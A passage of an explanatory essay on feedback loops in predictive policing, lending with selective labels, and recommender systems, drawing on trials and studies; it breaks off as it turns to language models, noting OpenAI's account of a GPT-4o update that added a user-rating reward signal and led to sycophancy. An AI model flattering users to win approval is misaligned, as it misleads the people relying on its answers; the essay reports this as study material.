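Mohler and colleagues tested the algorithm on real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the algorithm separately chose boxes to patrol for burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. A random draw decided which map the officers got, and they didn't know there were two kinds. Over 510 days, patrols of average length reduced crime by an estimated 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts'. Only the algorithm's reduction was statistically significant, and the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.

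The trial also compared forecasts with the crimes that people later reported. In the Southwest division, where each map was tested on days when officers didn't have it, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes and the analyst's 2.1%. In two districts of Kent, in England, where no officers acted on the forecasts, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, and an analyst's contained 6.8% and 4.0%. These are good results for boxes that covered about 1% of the land or less. But the 4.7% in Southwest amounts to 46 crimes in about 4,700 boxes, so roughly 99 boxes in 100 had no target crime during the shift.

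When Southwest officers did patrol the algorithm's boxes, the share of crime inside them was lower, at 3.9%. Mohler and colleagues attribute this to deterrence, which would make the forecast partly self-defeating, but the fall was from 46 crimes to 38 and could easily be chance. In the Oakland simulation, by contrast, patrols increased recorded crime.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) examined arrests from the same trial in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm. The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on those days, but the boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two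 divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% on algorithm days against 14.9% on analyst days.

They replied to Lum and Isaac that most systems of this kind use crimes that the public reports, so any loop would direct police towards places where residents were asking for them. Lum answered that the Oakland data also included crime reports that had not led to an arrest, and that reporting varies between neighbourhoods too. Both points can be right. The table above suggests that a system based on burglary reports is unlikely to create a runaway loop, but the Bogotá study suggests that it can still be wrong. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts focus on arrests or on crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

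The trial has a more basic weakness as evidence about feedback loops. It compared the algorithm with an analyst who used the same department's records, so a bias common to both maps would not appear as a difference between them. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated at random, so whatever officers recorded on an algorithm day was available to the analyst the next morning, and any slow change in the data would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues add that their results don't show whether arrests were already biased or whether stops and searches increased. To detect the loop, the police would have needed a holdout group of districts where neither patrols nor records depended on the algorithm.

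The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, later analysed predictions that PredPol had issued and found that they fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This is evidence about real output, which the Oakland study could not offer, but it doesn't establish that earlier patrols caused this pattern. PredPol responded to such criticism by saying that its algorithm uses no data on race, but in a segregated city an address can reveal much the same information.

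### How the programmes ended

By 2019 the LAPD was using PredPol only for car theft and theft from vehicles. That March, the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined a month of vehicle-location data covering 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving past. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building. The department's two systems for recording time spent in the boxes gave 3,877 and 901 hours for one area for the same year, and 9 and 373 hours for another. The Inspector General could not determine whether the program had reduced crime.

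The same review covered Operation LASER, a separate LAPD programme that used a points system to rank people as "chronic offenders". A person gained a point for each recent police contact that officers considered relevant, which in practice meant one involving a gun. The department then circulated details of the highest scorers so that officers could seek them out. A high score could therefore lead to more police contacts, which could raise the score further, even without machine learning. This feedback loop was probably weak for most people listed, since officers often reported that they couldn't find them.

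At the Police Commission's hearing on the review, one commissioner asked why the department didn't suspend its location-based tools until someone had evaluated them. The police chief, Michel Moore, said that losing PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage, according to Courthouse News. The department ended LASER's crime zones that April. A year later, in a memo dated 15 April 2020, Moore stopped the department's use of PredPol. BuzzFeed News reported that he attributed the decision in the memo to the city's financial crisis during the pandemic, while a campaigner from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credited years of community organising. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) reported that Moore spoke of projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Inspector General had noted a year earlier that the department was getting the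 software free.

Chicago's programme made predictions about individuals from the start. Lum and Isaac describe a "heat list" of roughly 400 residents whom the police expected to be involved in violence, based partly on arrest data. In 2013 a police commander visited one of them, 22-year-old Robert McDaniel, to warn him against committing further crimes, although he had no record of violence. The police stopped using the list in November 2019. Two months later, the city's Inspector General criticised its unreliable scores and the weight it could give to arrests that had not led to convictions. EU law now prohibits some such predictions about individuals.

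Kent Police in Britain stopped using PredPol in 2018, after about five years, saying it was hard to show that the forecasts had reduced crime. British forces have since turned to larger collections of data. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes tools under development with the American company Palantir that would let investigators use AI to analyse the contents of mobile phones.

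Other American cities ended or suspended predictive policing on different grounds. NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, records that Hagerstown cancelled its $15,000-a-year service in 2018 after a study found that crimes reported at a police station had skewed the predictions. Pittsburgh suspended its programme in June 2020. New Orleans banned predictive policing that December, and Oakland banned it in January 2021. The practice has continued elsewhere. In September 2026 Techdirt relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units were analysing people's financial activity and other data to suggest drivers for local police to stop, although the police did not suspect them of any specific crime.

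None of these programmes ended with a finding that an official or company was at fault for a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac had warned that software would make such findings less likely, because a police chief who once had to justify where officers went could now point to a forecast. In Los Angeles, a chief did have to defend the forecasts in public, to a civilian board that had an independent review to draw on. But showing that the patrols had distorted the crime records would have required first establishing where the patrols went, and the records of this in the department's own systems differed by thousands of hours.

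## What happens when a lender learns only from the loans it granted?

A lender knows exactly whom it refused, whereas the Los Angeles police had no reliable record of where their patrols went. But the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub granted 53,367 loans, of which 8,644, or 16%, ended in default. It rejected the other 337,277 applications, so they have no outcome. From the loan records alone, the default rate among everyone who applied could be anywhere from 2%, if all the rejected applicants would have repaid, to 89%, if none of them would have.

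These repayment records are selective labels, and the gaps in them are uneven. None of the 180,903 LendingClub applicants with a credit score below 660 got a loan. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, child welfare and financial auditing. A refused loan has no repayment history, whereas the trading program described in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) can look up how the market moved after it turned down a trade.

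### A mistake that refusal keeps alive

Suppose a repaid loan earns a bank 10 and a default costs it 40. If the chance of repayment is p, the average gain is 10p − 40(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 80%. One group of applicants would repay 85% of the time, but the bank's model estimates 75% because of an unlucky early sample. The bank expects to lose 2.5 on each loan, so it refuses the whole group. The next year's data contain no loans to the group, so retraining has nothing to correct the estimate with.

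The opposite mistake would not last. If the bank believed 85% would repay and only 75% did, it would lend, lose money and see the defaults in its next round of data. Retraining therefore tends to remove the errors that cost the bank money and keep those that wrongly exclude people.

A hundred test loans would reveal the error. The bank would expect to lose 250 on them, but on average 85 borrowers would repay and 15 would default, for a gain of 250. If the true repayment rate were 75%, the chance of 85 or more repayments would be only about 1%. To be equally sure that the rate is above 80%, the level above which lending to the group is profitable, the bank would need about 350 loans. Even that would cost little compared with refusing the whole group, which loses the bank 2,500 a year in profit if 1,000 people from the group apply each year.

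### Guessing the missing outcomes

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes the simplest response to selective labels as training and testing a model on approved applicants as though they were the whole population. The credit industry has a more careful method called reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have behaved and uses those estimates to build or test the model.

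*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions. One uses the existing model to label each rejected applicant as a good or bad risk, depending on whether the applicant's score is above or below a threshold. With an 80% threshold, the bank in the example would label everyone in the group as a defaulter, and the retrained model would rate them even lower than before. Another version, called parcelling, divides rejected applicants into bands by score and labels an assumed share of each band as defaulters. The bank would assume a 25% default rate for this group, or a higher rate if it followed the usual practice of treating rejected applicants as riskier than accepted ones. A third version gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones, but this doesn't help if the bank has accepted nobody like them.

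Many of these methods assume that rejected applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same recorded features. That assumption is plausible if a single documented rule made every decision. It fails if loan officers sometimes overrule the score because of something missing from the data, such as a court judgment for debt. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* reports that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

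Most studies of reject inference have tested it on accepted applicants, which Kozodoi and colleagues show to be misleading. They instead used a sample of loans that a real micro-lender had approved at random. Their own version of reject inference beat the alternatives, but they concluded that the approach has only "modest potential". They gained more by correcting how a lender evaluates its model. Their evaluation method combines the known outcomes with prior estimates of how many rejected applicants would default, and using it to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. However, a lender with a badly mistaken prior could still go wrong, and the bank in the example has such a prior.

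### Would a fairness rule break the loop?

A regulator could require the bank to approve the same share of applicants in every group, which would also produce some of the missing data. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies how such rules would affect borrowers' later credit scores. It assumes that repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. In one of its settings, a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, as in the example above, so the two sets of figures can be combined.

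| Chance of repayment | Bank's average gain per loan | Average change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −10 | −15 |
| 66.7% | −6.7 | 0 |
| 75% | −2.5 | +19 |
| 80% | 0 | +30 |
| 85% | +2.5 | +41 |

If a borrower's chance of repaying is between 67% and 80%, a loan loses the bank money but raises the borrower's score on average. Below 67%, it harms both. A bank that cares only about profit won't lend below 80%, so it doesn't lower any group's average score, but a rule that requires more lending could push it below 67%.

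Liu and colleagues simulated a bank's lending using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% black and 82% white. When the bank had to approve equal shares of both groups, it lent to so many black applicants with low scores that the group's average score fell. The bank met the rule this way because the white group was much larger, so cutting back on profitable loans to white applicants would have cost more than making unprofitable loans to black applicants. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank was stricter with everyone and the rule did not lower black applicants' average score. Liu and colleagues also tested a rule that requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. That rule caused no decline in either setting, though they proved that it can in others.

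The credit scores were real, but the gains and losses of points were assumptions. The model covers one round of lending and treats a refusal as having no effect on the applicant's score. It also assumes that the bank knows how likely people with each score are to repay. Liu and colleagues show that if the bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay, fairness rules are less likely to harm that group. So if the bank in the example had to lend to the group it now refuses, the group's average score would rise at a true repayment rate of 85% and fall at 60%. The bank can't tell from its records which rate is correct, because it has made no recent loans to the group.

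### Lending against the model's advice

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues prove in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) that a lender may need test loans, a form of exploration, however often it retrains. Their proof applies to a lender that starts with too strict a cut-off and whose training method changes the model only when it makes errors on the available data. If the model makes no errors on the loans it approved, retraining never extends credit to anyone it previously refused, and the lender never reaches the best policy. Other training methods can move the cut-off, so this doesn't prove that every real lender has the same problem.

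They also simulated a new bank that needs 70% of its loans to be repaid. The bank starts with a fixed credit-score cut-off, collects repayment data and trains a model on them. If the first cut-off was 650 or higher, the model's lending decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected, because the model had to extrapolate from borrowers with high scores to applicants with low ones. LendingClub's lowest score, 660, is in that range, but LendingClub knew more about its applicants than the simulated bank, which had only their scores.

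The remedy is what Kilbertus and colleagues call an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant at least a small chance of approval. If 2,000 people from the refused group apply and the bank approves one in twenty at random, it gets its hundred test loans. When it retrains, it counts each loan twenty times so that the group has its proper weight in the data. But one unlucky default also counts twenty times, so small chances of approval produce noisy estimates.

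A bank can do this without turning away good applicants at random. In one version of the policy, everyone the model favours gets a loan, and everyone else has a chance of getting one that shrinks as their predicted risk rises. Kilbertus and colleagues tested their policies on invented data and on records of criminal defendants in Florida, where the decision was whether to release someone. Exploration reduced performance slightly at first, but by the hundredth round the exploring policies had done better in total than fixed cut-offs. The paper acknowledges that the Florida records probably had selective labels too, and the experiment did not affect whether anyone was released or detained.

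*Optimal Information Acquisition Strategies* (2024) analyses how a theoretical online lender that charges a fixed interest rate should spread out its tests, and finds that a series of small experiments, each building on the last, is best. The lender might make 25 test loans, for example, and stop early if most of them failed.

### People who stop applying

Exploration can only reach people who apply. Members of a group may leave a system that serves them badly, as non-native speakers abandon voice assistants that misunderstand them. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) modelled this process. In each round, the developer trains a model to minimise average error over the current users, then some users leave and new ones arrive. Suppose 1,000 people join each group every round, and the share of each group that leaves equals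 the model's error rate for that group. A group with a 10% error rate then levels off at 10,000 users, and a group with a 50% error rate at 2,000. The next model fits the larger group more closely because that group supplies most of the data.

A model can come to serve one group worse than another even if the two start out equal. In a simulation, both groups began with 1,000 users and the model served them about equally well. Random fluctuations gradually gave one group a slight majority, and each retraining then favoured it a little more. In most runs, the model's accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Hashimoto and colleagues prevented this with a training method that ignores the examples the model already handles well and gives extra weight to those it handles worst. The method kept accuracy at about 80% without using data on who belonged to which group.

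The researchers also tested the new method with a thousand crowd workers. Each retyped ten tweets using an autocomplete system and then said whether they would keep using it. Half retyped tweets in African-American English. Among these workers, the new method raised the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%, and it lowered the share only slightly among the others. But the researchers assigned the dialects regardless of what the workers themselves spoke, and they calculated the long-run effects from the survey answers, not from people leaving a real service.

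Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using this method for loans, because the people it protects may not be those who have suffered discrimination. Their model of how people leave a system that serves them poorly is still relevant to lenders. If years of refusals have taught creditworthy people not to apply, a bank could approve applicants at random and still miss them.

### What real lenders have found

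Some lenders have made loans that they would have refused under their usual rules. The best-documented case is a South African company that offered four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, report that the company's managers suspected branch staff of being too strict. In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches sorted 1,492 rejected first-time applicants into 705 hopeless cases and 787 marginal ones. A computer then picked 325 of the marginal applicants at random for the officers to approve. The officers' pay made them cautious, and they approved only 53% of those 325.

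The extra loans appear to have made a profit, though substantially less than ordinary loans did. Six to twelve months later, the applicants the computer had picked were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the other marginal applicants, and about 6 points less likely to report household hunger. They also showed signs of greater stress. After two years they were 7 points more likely to have a credit score, but being picked had no detectable effect on the scores themselves.

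This supports the managers' suspicion only for applicants near the cut-off whom the officers were willing to accept. The 705 hopeless cases had no chance of a loan, so the trial could not reveal mistakes about them. The trial also doesn't show what happens when a lender retrains on its test loans, because a bank took over the company before it could apply the results.

A digital lender in Nigeria went further in a later trial with new applicants in 2019 and 2020. It approved a randomly chosen half regardless of their credit score and applied its usual threshold to the rest, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. The researchers surveyed 1,618 people about three months later, and their paper, *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), examines how the loans affected borrowers' welfare. A lender could use the same design to correct its model, because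 it produces repayment data for borrowers at every score.

A rival with a different model can also expose a lender's mistakes. Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) used an American online platform's loan records to compare its model with a traditional one. The traditional model would have been 70% more likely to reject applicants. Those who gained most from the platform's model were "invisible primes", people with low scores and short credit histories who rarely default. They closely resemble the group in the example, though the comparison provides little evidence about people whom both models would reject.

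These field studies show that lenders refuse some people who would repay, but none of the studies followed a lender through several rounds of retraining. The evidence that retraining preserves such mistakes, or that exploration corrects them, comes from proofs and simulations.

### Who should pay for a failed test loan?

In the example, 15 of the hundred test loans fail. The bank loses 600 on those and earns 850 on the rest, but a borrower who defaults has no profits from other loans to offset the loss. By Liu and colleagues' figures, each defaulter would lose 150 points of credit score. The South African lender pursued defaulters with phone calls from collection agents, court summonses and wage deductions.

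If a bank's own model predicts that a quarter of these people will default and the bank doesn't tell them, it is a weak defence to say that they asked for a loan and were free to decline it. Karlan and Zinman's lender did not tell applicants that chance had played any part in the decision.

There is a good case for making the bank pay, because it chose to run the test, will profit from what it learns, and can spread 15 losses over all its lending. It could write off the failed test loans and keep them out of borrowers' credit files. But if borrowers knew this in advance, some might not try as hard to repay, and the bank would learn less about how they behave under an ordinary loan. If it kept the policy secret, borrowers would take on the debt without knowing they were protected. A bank could instead tell applicants about the test and limit what a defaulter can lose, though its data would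 be somewhat less accurate.

The bank has a reason to avoid testing even when it would learn something valuable. In South Africa, the extra loans gave more people a credit score, which rival lenders can also see, so a lender that pays for the tests shares the benefit with its competitors. This is a reason for lenders to split the cost, or for public funds to cover part of it. If nobody runs the tests, the harm falls on the 85% of the group who would have repaid, and no lender's accounts record it.

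## Do recommender systems change the people they learn from?

Recommender systems choose and rank the videos, posts or products each user sees. Like lenders, they produce selective labels, because users can't click on a video the system never showed them. Critics often treat three separate claims about these systems as one: that the logs are an inaccurate record of what users want, that users see an increasingly narrow range of material, and that users' interests and opinions change. Any of these claims can be true without the others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

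### What a click records

People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so a platform that treats every click as a sign of preference is partly learning about its own ranking. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this algorithmic confounding, which occurs when a platform models its users' behaviour without accounting for what it recommended to them.

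In one study, simulated users pick the item with the highest score, which is how much they expect to like it multiplied by a weight for its place in the list. The weight for the nth place is n^(−0.8), which is 1 for the top place and 0.16 for the tenth. Suppose a user values one video at 0.3 and another at 0.9. If the first is at the top and the second is tenth, the user picks the first, because 0.3 is more than 0.9 × 0.16, or 0.14. The log then records a choice of the video that the user values a third as much as the other, and retraining a model on that log favors keeping that video at the top.

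Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived at every step. In one version, the platform trained its model once, after 50 steps. In the other, it retrained at each of 90 steps on all the data so far. Chaney and colleagues measured overlap by pairing each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had. Two people who have each watched 50 videos, 20 of them the same, score 20/80, or 0.25. They compared the results with those of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences.

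When the model was trained only once, the overlap between similar users rose slightly above the benchmark and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, the overlap rose above the benchmark and kept growing, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they consumed. This happened with every method except recommending at random. The users who lost the most enjoyment were generally those whose behaviour had moved closest to someone else's.

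Chaney and colleagues kept users' tastes fixed. People on a real platform may therefore behave more and more alike even if their tastes don't, and the platform's owner can't tell from the logs alone whether their tastes are becoming more alike too.

Such logs are also a poor test of a new model. The old system's recommendations influenced past clicks, so a new model can score well by resembling the old one. In preliminary tests, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data to correct for this made users better off and their behaviour less uniform. They advise platforms at least to record information about the recommender alongside users' behaviour, because otherwise nobody can later separate the recommender's influence from users' own preferences.

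### Narrower feeds and stronger interests

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between a filter bubble, in which the system selects a limited range of content, and an echo chamber, in which repeated exposure changes the user's interests. In the paper's simplest model, each exposure to a topic changes a user's interest in it from μ to (1 + k)μ + b. If k is 0.02 and b is 0, an interest of 1 grows to 7.2 after a hundred exposures and keeps growing with further exposure. The paper calls a loop degenerate when interests can move without limit from where they began.

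If k is instead negative, say −0.1, and b is 0.1, a user whose interest starts at 3 tires of the topic. Their interest falls to about 1.2 after twenty exposures and settles at 1, however often the system shows the topic.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user whose interests do reinforce themselves. The system had 100 items and showed five at each of 5,000 steps. Each click, or failure to click, shifted the user's interest in that item. Every system except one that chose at random soon narrowed its selection to about five items, which also became the user's strongest interests. A system that knew the user's current interests exactly pushed those interests to extremes faster than systems that learned them from clicks. A developer who improved only prediction accuracy could therefore make this problem worse.

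Exploration can correct a lender's mistakes, but its effects here were mixed. A little random noise in the accurate system's rankings sped up the change in interests by uncovering items that hooked the user faster, while more noise slowed the change. A steady supply of new items also helped, since a system could then avoid showing the same one indefinitely. But systems that could already identify the items the user liked best, or those that would hook the user fastest, kept recommending them anyway.

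The simulation can't show whether real people have a positive k, because Jiang and colleagues assumed it. Later simulations of recommenders that learn to shift their users have the same limit. Evidence of narrower exposure is easier to find. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of the film-recommendation site MovieLens, which found that the range of films the site recommended and people watched shrank over time.

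Facebook users saw mostly one-sided political sources, but few saw only one side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured what American adults saw in mid-2020. The median user got 50.4% of content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. These figures cover only three months, so they don't show whether feeds had narrowed, and they partly reflect whom people choose as friends.

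### Changing feeds on Facebook and Instagram

To find out whether a feed changes people, researchers need to alter it for some users at random and compare them with the rest. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on several such experiments around the 2020 American election. The academics had the final say over what they published.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' personalised feeds with chronological ones for three months. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, political content on Facebook rose by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, while uncivil content fell by 43%. People also spent less time on both platforms,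 but the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation or political knowledge. In a separate experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut political news by more than half and left participants knowing less about the news, but did not significantly affect polarisation.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo-chamber idea more directly. They worked with 23,377 Facebook users and, for a randomly chosen half, moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed. Such posts fell from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%, or from about 143 views a day to 92. Participants became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.12 would take someone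 in the middle of the range past about 5% of the other people.)

Facebook's ordinary feed changed during these experiments. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, some to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate Facebook data set, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment. The chronological feed may have looked bad partly because Meta had temporarily improved the feed that Guess and colleagues compared it with. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the periods don't match exactly. Because their evidence concerns what people saw, it casts more doubt on the idea that Facebook's algorithm normally protects users from misinformation than on the finding that attitudes stayed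 the same.

### Bots and a copy of YouTube

Critics accuse YouTube more often than any other platform of leading people towards extreme material. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tested this with bots, automated accounts that imitated real viewers. They took the viewing histories of 125 people, most of whom watched some far-right content. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, which gave YouTube identical evidence about their tastes. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed recommendations: one took the top suggestion, one took a random suggestion from the sidebar and one took a random suggestion from the homepage.

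On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, and the gap was largest for the heaviest consumers of far-right content. In a second test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but stayed longer on the homepage.

This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations did not, on their own, lead viewers to extremes in the period studied, which began in late 2021, after YouTube had substantially changed its algorithm in 2019. But bots have no opinions for recommendations to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between a person's viewing and the recommended path as the person's own preference, which years of earlier recommendations may have helped to form.

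Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, used human viewers instead. They built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants. In three, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Some participants got three recommendations that took the same side as the last video, while others got two from each side. The fourth experiment compared sequences of increasingly extreme videos with sequences that stayed at one level of extremity.

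The slanted recommendations affected what people chose to watch but did not detectably polarise their attitudes. People watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so the study tested only the effect of a single sitting. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), acknowledged practical limits on how small an effect academic experiments can detect.

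### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The strongest evidence that an ordinary feed can change political opinions comes from X, formerly Twitter. In 2023 its users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Of the 4,965 who finished, about three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed. The table gives the results for four groups, defined by their feeds before and during the experiment.

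| Feed before → during | Republican policy priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Negative view of Zelensky | Follows a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

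Turning on the algorithm shifted people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. It did not detectably change which party they supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began following more accounts of conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, they would still have seen posts from accounts the algorithm had introduced, and the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been nine percentage points higher than in the feeds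 of people who had never switched.

This is a plausible reason for the effects to last, but the experiment did not observe it directly. No participant was randomly assigned to switch the algorithm on and later off. Gauthier and colleagues inferred persistence by comparing people who had originally chosen the chronological feed with people who had been using the algorithmic one. The two groups may differ in ways that affect how they respond to a feed, such as how much they like to be in control. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the difference in results, but the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured traits could contribute to it. The data on feeds also came from only the 599 participants who ran a browser extension at the end. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for seven weeks, switch it off, and survey people again months later.

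### From weeks to years

An effect too small to detect in three months could still matter over ten years. Suppose a feed increases hostility between party supporters by 0.005 standard deviations a month. After three months the increase would be at most 0.015, below the 0.019 that Nyhan and colleagues could detect for this measure. If none of it faded, it would reach 0.6 after ten years, a very large change. If a fifth of the accumulated effect faded each month, it would never exceed 0.025. A three-month experiment can't show which of these would happen.

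Most participants had also used these platforms for years. If a feed had already changed them, a few months with a different one might not reverse the change, as the results from X suggest. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design can't measure the effects of earlier use, and they call for longer experiments and studies of new users.

None of this is a reason to assume that the long-run effects are large. The Facebook experiment found no sign that its results varied with users' age or how long they had been members. On X, people who had just spent seven weeks with the algorithm held much the same views as those who already used it. If the effect built up over years, the established users' views should have shifted further. This comparison is weak because people had chosen their original feeds, but it doesn't support the idea that the algorithm's influence keeps growing. News and politics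 also make up only about 7% each of what the median user sees on Facebook, and most people hear about politics from many other sources.

Experiments that remove people from a platform have had mixed results. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation, and another in 2020 in which leaving appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own standard of evidence.

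### What Facebook learned from its 2018 change

Feed experiments can also miss effects on the people who write the posts. Facebook users with altered feeds and users with ordinary feeds drew on the same publishers, so comparing the two groups would miss any change in what publishers produced. The Los Angeles patrol trial would have missed a slow change in the police records in much the same way.

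In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions", and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the change would be good for people's wellbeing. The company used a points score as a proxy for worthwhile contact between people. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, drawing on internal documents, described the score in the Wall Street Journal in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment thirty, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. Staff also discussed a decline in interaction among users as another motive for the change.

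Angry arguments produce many comments, and publishers noticed. Hagey and Horwitz report that Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in 2018 that the most divisive material was spreading best and that this encouraged publishers to make more of it. Facebook's researchers reported in April 2019 that political parties in Europe had the same complaint. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. This is a feedback loop in which publishers and parties post more of what the ranking promotes, and the ranking model then learns from people's reactions to those posts.

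These reports are not controlled measurements. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and parties have other reasons to attack their opponents. But the company's own data scientists also wrote that the approach was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news, and they found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

In spring 2020 Facebook responded by removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains, but only for political and health content. When a team proposed extending the change to other content, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it substantially reduced the interactions score, according to a manager's notes of the meeting. In September 2020 the company stopped giving any weight to the angry emoji. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*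 (Washington Post, 2021) that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active as before. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the likelihood of comments and shares on political posts.

A Facebook engineering executive told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any ranking goal and that the company had a team to deal with this. That is a reasonable defence of the original decision in January 2018, since the company may not have foreseen how publishers would respond, but it is much less convincing after April 2019, when Facebook had a report from its own researchers on what the parties were doing. Bagchi and colleagues note that the company also later withdrew some of its fixes, the emergency measures from the 2020 election, and that some employees said it did so for the sake of growth.

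## Do language models trained on their users drift in the same way?

Facebook's ranking only chose among posts that other people had written, but a chatbot writes its own material, so training it on users' reactions changes the content directly. Language models can also learn from their own effects without user feedback, when text or labels produced by one model end up in another's training data. Two companies have described the first kind of loop in their own products, while knowledge of the second comes mostly from experiments.

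### The GPT-4o update

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer usually adjusts it by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several such scores, called reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory.

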